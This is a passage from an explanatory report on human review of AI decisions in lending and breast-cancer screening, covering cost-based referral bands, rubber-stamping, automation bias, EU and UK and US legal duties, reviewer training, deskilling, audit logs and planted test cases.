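A lender can work out a similar division from its profits and losses. Suppose it earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. It then breaks even when the probability of default, *p*, is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. Without a review, the lender approves applicants below this cut-off and rejects those above it.

Now suppose the lender could find out for certain who would repay. Below 10%, this would save it from the defaults, which is worth 900*p* per applicant. Above 10%, it would let the lender accept the good borrowers it now rejects, which is worth 100(1 − *p*). A real loan officer can't achieve that, so suppose a review captures a quarter of this value and costs 15. It pays below the cut-off if

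225*p* > 15, so *p* must be above about 6.7%,

and above the cut-off if

25(1 − *p*) > 15, so *p* must be below 40%.

The referral band therefore runs from 6.7% to 40%. Reviews are worth most at 10%, where each one brings in 22.5 and costs 15. Of 1,000 applicants with a 10% risk of default, 100 would default. An officer who refused 30 of those 100, and wrongly refused 45 good borrowers, would save 27,000 and forgo 4,500. The net gain before review costs is 22,500, or 22.5 per applicant.

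The band extends much further above the cut-off than below it, because there are few defaults to prevent at a 3% risk, but even at 35%, about two thirds of the applicants the lender would reject are good borrowers. A lender that referred the cases where the outcome was hardest to predict would choose badly, because those applicants have a risk near 50%, where a review brings in only 12.5.

The assumption that officers capture a quarter of the value on every kind of loan is doubtful, because people in the car-loan experiment fell furthest behind the algorithm on risky and complex loans. A lender could estimate the share for each kind of borrower and set a separate band for each.

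The lender can check the upper part of the band more easily than the lower part, because above 10% a review changes the outcome only by approving a loan, which the lender can then follow up. Below 10%, a review changes the outcome only by refusing a loan, which leaves the lender with nothing to follow up.

### When reviewers rubber-stamp

If an officer accepts the model's recommendation without thinking, the review adds nothing. Suppose this happens in some share of cases, and that these reviews still cost 15 because the officer has to hold the interview and complete the file.

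| Reviews rubber-stamped | Share of the value captured | Referral band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.7% to 40% |
| One in ten | 22.5% | 7.4% to 33% |
| One in five | 20% | 8.3% to 25% |
| One in three | 16.7% | No band |

Once one review in three is careless, the lender would do as well to follow the model for every applicant. Perfect knowledge is worth at most 90 per applicant, and a review would then provide at most a sixth of that, which only just covers its cost.

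The band shrinks less if rubber-stamping saves time. If an officer spent no time on these cases, the review would cost the lender nothing and the band would not shrink. But tired officers at the Zhejiang lender would still have to spend half an hour with each applicant.

A lender that kept the original band after its officers became careless would lose money on reviews without noticing, because the officers would still review the same number of applications.

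### Confident errors

Some systems send a case to a person when the AI's score is inconclusive. Health Imaging describes one that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when the AI's confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding. These systems don't refer cases that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

Lenders accept some confident errors because finding them would cost more than it saves. Of 1,000 loan applicants with a 2% risk of default, 20 will default and lose the lender 18,000 in total. Reviewing all 1,000 applications would cost 15,000 and prevent only a quarter of that loss, or 4,500.

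The outcome is different if the score itself is wrong. Suppose a group of applicants with forged accounts all get a score of 2% but have a true risk of 12%. The lender loses an average of 20 on each of them, and none of them meets an officer who might ask to see the shop. The lender learns of the mistake only as the loans go bad. If the model instead gives sound borrowers a risk of 60%, the lender rejects them automatically and may never learn of the mistake.

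The equivalent in screening is a cancer with a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a negative screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader. Many of these cancers may not have been visible at screening, so a low score was not necessarily a mistake.

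A good threshold can also become outdated. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's system on British mammograms and then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care. The system's scores were distributed differently at those sites than in the earlier data, so the thresholds needed recalibrating. If a hospital automatically clears examinations that the AI rates as normal, such a shift can lead it to clear some that show cancer.

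### When uncertainty falls unequally on groups

A referral band can treat groups differently even if the model's scores are accurate for each of them. For example, two groups of borrowers might each have an average default risk of 8%, with 90% of members at 2% and 10% at 62%. The first group has long credit histories, so the model can tell its low-risk and high-risk members apart. The second group has short histories, so the model can't tell them apart and gives everyone a score of 8%. If scores from 6.7% to 40% go to a loan officer, everyone in the second group is referred, while the model approves the low-risk members of the first group and rejects the others without referring anyone.

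Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, draw on research that finds uncertain predictions concentrated in under-represented groups. In lending, they attribute this to past discrimination and limited data, which leave some applicants with incomplete or unreliable credit histories. When uncertain cases go to a loan officer, these applicants wait longer for a decision, and their outcomes depend more on which officer they get. The wait doesn't benefit them if the officer accepts the AI's recommendation without reviewing it.

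A review can hurt or help applicants in the second group, depending on which side of the cut-off they are on. At their average risk of 8%, the lender would otherwise have approved them all, so the officer can only take loans away. If their average risk were 12%, the lender would otherwise have rejected them all, and a review would be their only chance of a loan. To check whether its band is fair, a lender has to look at referrals on each side of the cut-off separately, because a total count doesn't distinguish them.

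Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions. In *selective abstention*, the decision-maker doesn't see the prediction. In *selective friction*, she sees it with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. They prefer friction, largely on legal grounds, and object that abstention assumes people judge uncertain cases better without the AI. They argue that in lending, the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can. This argument is fair when the officer has only the application form, but less so when she has interviewed the applicant.

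Agarwal's rule, which is based on measurements of radiologists' performance, recommends abstention for most of the doubtful X-rays. The predictions that misled the radiologists were already visibly uncertain, so a yellow flag might not have helped much. Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether friction improves decisions. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with loan officers.

The problem is less evident in screening, where the British study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. A programme that used the AI to sort examinations would still need to check whether some groups got a second reader, or any reader, more often than others.

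## Legal duties, training and audits

Hospitals and lenders rely on people to catch the AI's errors in whichever cases they leave to human review, and lawmakers rely on these reviewers too. Many of the rules that affect AI in radiology and lending require that a person can overrule the software, or that a rejected applicant can ask for a person to step in. None of them sets a minimum share of AI errors that this person has to catch.

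### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring of individuals and most medical imaging software. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires the provider (the company behind the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

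This is only a duty to make awareness possible. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a particular radiologist was unaware of her own bias. The article also doesn't mention under-reliance, which seems to have been the main problem in Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, here hospitals and lenders, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Lenders must tell applicants that they are using the system, but this duty doesn't extend to patients if the AI is high-risk only because it is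 a medical device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must cover human oversight.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the Zhejiang officers added almost no profit in their busiest hours, but a software provider can do little about a loan officer's caseload. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover caseloads, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

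None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore use an older mammography program for years without being subject to these duties, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

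The amendments also weakened a general duty on employers. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the medical device industry wanted device law to be the single route to compliance but did not get it. A separate Commission proposal would, if adopted, make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

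The traffic-light systems that Züger and colleagues studied in German banks may fall outside the Act, because it doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Data protection law does cover such software when it processes personal data.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, human involvement is genuine only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision still counts as automated if an employee routinely applies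 the computer's result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could have been left without protection, because the bureau would not have counted as making a decision and the lender couldn't have explained the score.

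A lender's override rate is poor evidence of whether the lender draws strongly on a score. Officers like those in Zhejiang could approve many loans against a model's advice and still follow it almost every time it recommended denial. The German adviser who is supposed to reject every applicant with a red light is a clearer case of strong reliance.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to the smallest-change explanation, which helps applicants more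 than it helps someone checking the model for errors.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a Commission proposal to stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped this change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the member states approved their position on 21 October 2026 but must still negotiate with the Parliament, so the present Article 22 remains in force.

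The United Kingdom has already replaced its rule on solely automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines them as decisions taken with no "meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, lenders have had more freedom to automate decisions based on ordinary personal data, provided that they inform the applicant and let her comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rules for health data are stricter, so it would probably be legally harder for a British screening programme to clear mammograms without a human reader than for a lender to automate its approvals.

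When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many errors she should find, though ministers can add detail by regulation.

### American rules on reasons and decision support

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The regulation doesn't require a person to take part in the decision, but its official commentary covers lenders that refer a band of scores to an officer. If a score falls in this "gray band" and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from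 both the score and the officer's assessment. If the application passed the scoring stage but the officer refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment alone.

An officer who accepts a doubtful score without checking it therefore has no reason of her own to give. Having to give one is only a weak check on her, because she can pick a plausible reason from the file, and the requirement doesn't apply to loans she wrongly approves.

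A 2016 American law exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so needn't rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that marks mammograms is a device, while one that suggests a diagnosis from written notes may not be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026 but could not extend the exemption to image analysis, because the statute excludes it.

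The exemption makes sense if doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation catch its errors. But the radiologists in Spitzer's study repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't. FDA clearance also doesn't establish how well radiologists will use a device. Pesapane counts more than 1,100 FDA-cleared radiology AI devices and argues that the bottleneck is now putting them into practice.

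### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and shift blame from those who built the system or chose to use it to the employee who made the final decision.

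Green wants institutions to take over this responsibility. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that his proposal also includes democratic review and approval.

Several experiments support Green's view of what people can do. The professionals in the European study followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, and Taib's experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. But his claim does not hold for every arrangement. In MASAI, radiologists made every recall decision, and sensitivity was higher with AI than without it. The microlender's evaluators also improved on an already accurate algorithm when they had its rationale and enough information.

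One reply to Green is that the law could make the oversight duty testable. At present, a firm can often comply on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A regulator could instead require a lender to show that its officers catch a stated share of known errors in realistic files, in the time they normally have.

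Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the EU AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, into a checklist of questions for developers. Their example is hiring software, not lending software, and they leave measuring the checklist's effect to later research. They also found that a company building on another firm's language model may not get the technical information it needs to answer the questions. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could include performance tests.

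A testable duty would answer Green's worry about blame only if a failed test had consequences for the organisation. Suppose a lender's officers catch 4 of 20 known errors. Green would object to disciplining them. The lender could instead reduce their caseload, give them better information, change which cases they review or stop using the model. Green also asks for evidence that oversight works, so he and the supporters of testable duties mainly disagree about who should approve the system and whether passing such a test is enough.

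### What juries make of a disagreement

Radiologists also face legal pressure from patients who sue. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, but the drop from 56% could be due to chance.

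This gives radiologists a reason to recommend follow-up for marks they don't believe. The median radiologist in the CheXpert experiment treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability of disease reaches 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Suppose a miss were bad only because of the risk of losing in court. If that risk rises from 56% to 73%, a miss becomes about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28%. The real change should be smaller, since radiologists also want to avoid misses for the patient's sake. But two radiologists in the aneurysm study expected to recommend such follow-up in practice, and a patient is much less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan than over a missed bleed.

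Information about the AI's errors can help the radiologist's defence. When mock jurors also learned how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. This information made less difference in the lung-cancer case. The mock jurors read short descriptions on their own, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

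If a hospital records how often its AI is wrong, those records might help a patient prove that a radiologist dismissed a correct alert. Radiologists may therefore be reluctant to keep them unless the law protects records made for quality improvement.

In the EU, the manufacturer may share the liability. A new Product Liability Directive covers software and lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving negligence. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not the financial loss from a refused loan.

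### Training with known errors

The best-known experiments on training people to resist automation bias come from outside radiology and lending. Using simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that training about the bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. If this carries over to radiology, teaching readers about the bias would help them reject false marks, but not find the cancers that Taib's readers missed because the AI hadn't marked them.

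Letting people experience the machine's failures in training may work better than warning them. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it make some wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the relevant information, though still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show precisely how many wrong decisions such training prevents.

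Practice can also make people less likely to miss rare targets. In a simulated airport baggage search, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice with frequent weapons and feedback after each bag. This helped them keep finding weapons later, when weapons were rare and there was no feedback. A screening programme could try the same approach by starting a session with a short set of cancers, including some that the AI had missed.

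Training cases must also include plenty of correct advice. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the person makes 800 right decisions alone and 890 with the AI. Someone who learned to reject all of the AI's advice would never switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but would go back to 800 right decisions. Trainers should score both how often trainees accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

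Pesapane, a radiologist, recommends teaching residents nine skills for working with AI, including finding out what data the manufacturer trained the model on, not mistaking a score of 87 for an 87% chance of cancer, noticing when they start to read faster, and disagreeing with the AI aloud in front of colleagues. He would judge any course on AI in imaging by whether it teaches radiologists to notice before anyone else when a tool is failing in their own department. He offers no evidence that teaching these skills changes how residents read. Showing radiologists examples may not be enough, since Agarwal's participants looked at 50 X-rays with CheXpert's predictions before they started and still treated its evidence as independent of their own.

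Loan officers can practise on old loans, since the lender knows which borrowers repaid. But they can't learn much from those files about applicants the lender would normally refuse. Officers who get feedback only on approved loans may learn to spot wrong approvals but not wrong denials.

### Loss of skill

People who always work with AI may get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. Before they had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in the examinations they still did without AI, they found one in 22.4%.

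The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also compared only the three months before the change with the three months after. The doctors were experienced and probably had not forgotten how to recognise a polyp so quickly. They may have paid less attention because they were used to a program that pointed polyps out. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient examined when the AI was not working.

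Taib's experiment measured what radiologists missed while using AI, not how they read after months of using it, so it doesn't settle whether they lose skill. Residents face a different risk, because they might never acquire the skill. The Zhejiang lender brought officers back after two and a half years of full automation. A lender in that position could compare the officers' judgement on old files before and after the break.

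A hospital or lender could have staff handle a few cases without AI to keep in practice. In the 1,000-case example, doing this for 5% of cases would lead to 4.5 more wrong decisions, because the person is right 80% of the time alone and 89% with the AI. Practising on old cases avoids these extra errors, though people may take old cases less seriously.

### What to record

The table shows how a hospital or lender could record the four facts that any measure of reliance needs.

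| Fact | In screening | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Recall or not, entered before the AI's output appears | Approve or refuse, entered before the recommendation appears |
| Advice | Score, marks and software version | Recommendation, terms, factor list and model version |
| Final decision | Recall or not | Approve or refuse, with the terms |
| Outcome | Biopsy, or follow-up for interval cancers | Repayment, for approved loans only |

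Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these needn't include what the person thought before seeing the system's advice. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but an interval cancer can take two years to appear. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

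Pesapane recommends a one-line note each time the radiologist's reading overrides the model's or the model's overrides hers. That is a good start, but an auditor also needs to review cases where the two agreed. In the 1,000-case example, the person and the AI finish with 110 wrong decisions, of which only 40 are overrides. The other 70 are among the 930 cases where the person ended up agreeing with the AI, so an auditor who reviews only overrides will miss most of the errors and all of the over-reliance.

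Reviewing all 930 agreements is a lot of work, but an auditor can narrow the search if the log includes each person's first judgement. In 150 of these cases, the person switched to the AI's answer, and 30 of the switches were wrong. The auditor can review all 150 and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because in the remaining 40 errors, the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, and the auditor can't use the log to tell these cases from correct agreements until the outcome is known.

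An audit can also compare many similar applicants to find discrimination. Lenders in the EU have had difficulty doing this for ethnicity because the GDPR restricts the use of data on it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

### Why ordinary logs are slow

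Even with a complete log, it takes a long time to measure how well someone catches the AI's errors. Suppose a radiologist has seen 20 cases in which the AI was wrong and got 12 right, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the radiologist's true rate could be below half or above three quarters.

In the earlier screening example, the AI missed one cancer in about 1,700 mammograms, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would need almost seven years to collect those 20 cases. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would require about 92 missed cancers, or roughly 30 years of reading, and the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times by then.

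A department with ten such readers could collect 20 missed cancers in eight months by pooling their results, but it would then know only the group's average performance. A lender's log fills up faster because defaults are more common than missed cancers, but the lender still can't use it to identify wrong denials.

### Planted test cases

A faster method is to plant cases whose answers the auditor already knows. Airport security has done this for years. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and after the screener decides, a message shows that the weapon was not real. A radiology department could similarly add old mammograms to the worklist, including some with cancers that the AI missed. If each reader were given two of these missed cancers a week, they would see 20 in ten weeks instead of in seven years.

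Planted cases can also change how carefully readers search. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader who sees 100 mammograms a week normally sees a cancer less than once a week. Adding two planted cancers a week makes cancer more than four times as common, which may make her search harder than usual. Her score would then overstate her performance in ordinary weeks, although patients would benefit from the extra care while the tests continued. Planting healthy cases with false marks, and cases with correct advice, would keep readers from learning that an unfamiliar case means the AI is wrong.

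The main safety rule for tests should be never to attach false advice to a real patient's scan or a live loan application. A woman whose cancer is left unmarked for a test could die of it. Using an old case with a known outcome avoids this risk, but the hospital has to make sure the case can't enter a real patient's record or trigger a letter, and has to tell the reader it was a test as soon as they have decided. If the hospital tells them late, a second radiologist may waste time on the case. Readers should also treat every case as real, because someone who suspects a test might dismiss an unusual scan from a real patient.

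Testing staff without their knowledge would damage trust, so they should know that the worklist contains planted cases but not which ones they are. The hospital also needs a lawful basis for reusing past patients' images and should remove the names from them. It should not discipline anyone over a score like 12 out of 20, because the interval around that score is too wide to rank one reader against another. It can pool readers' results to decide whether the software, the display or the workload needs to change.

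Planting cases is harder for a lender whose officers interview applicants. The lender would need an actor with a convincing business and a matching credit history, and each test would take half an hour instead of half a minute. It would be easier to test officers on old files outside the live queue, much as British breast-screening readers already take regular test sets. The officers would know it was a test and could not ask the applicant anything, so the results would show whether they can find an error in a file, but not whether they still look for one late in the working day.
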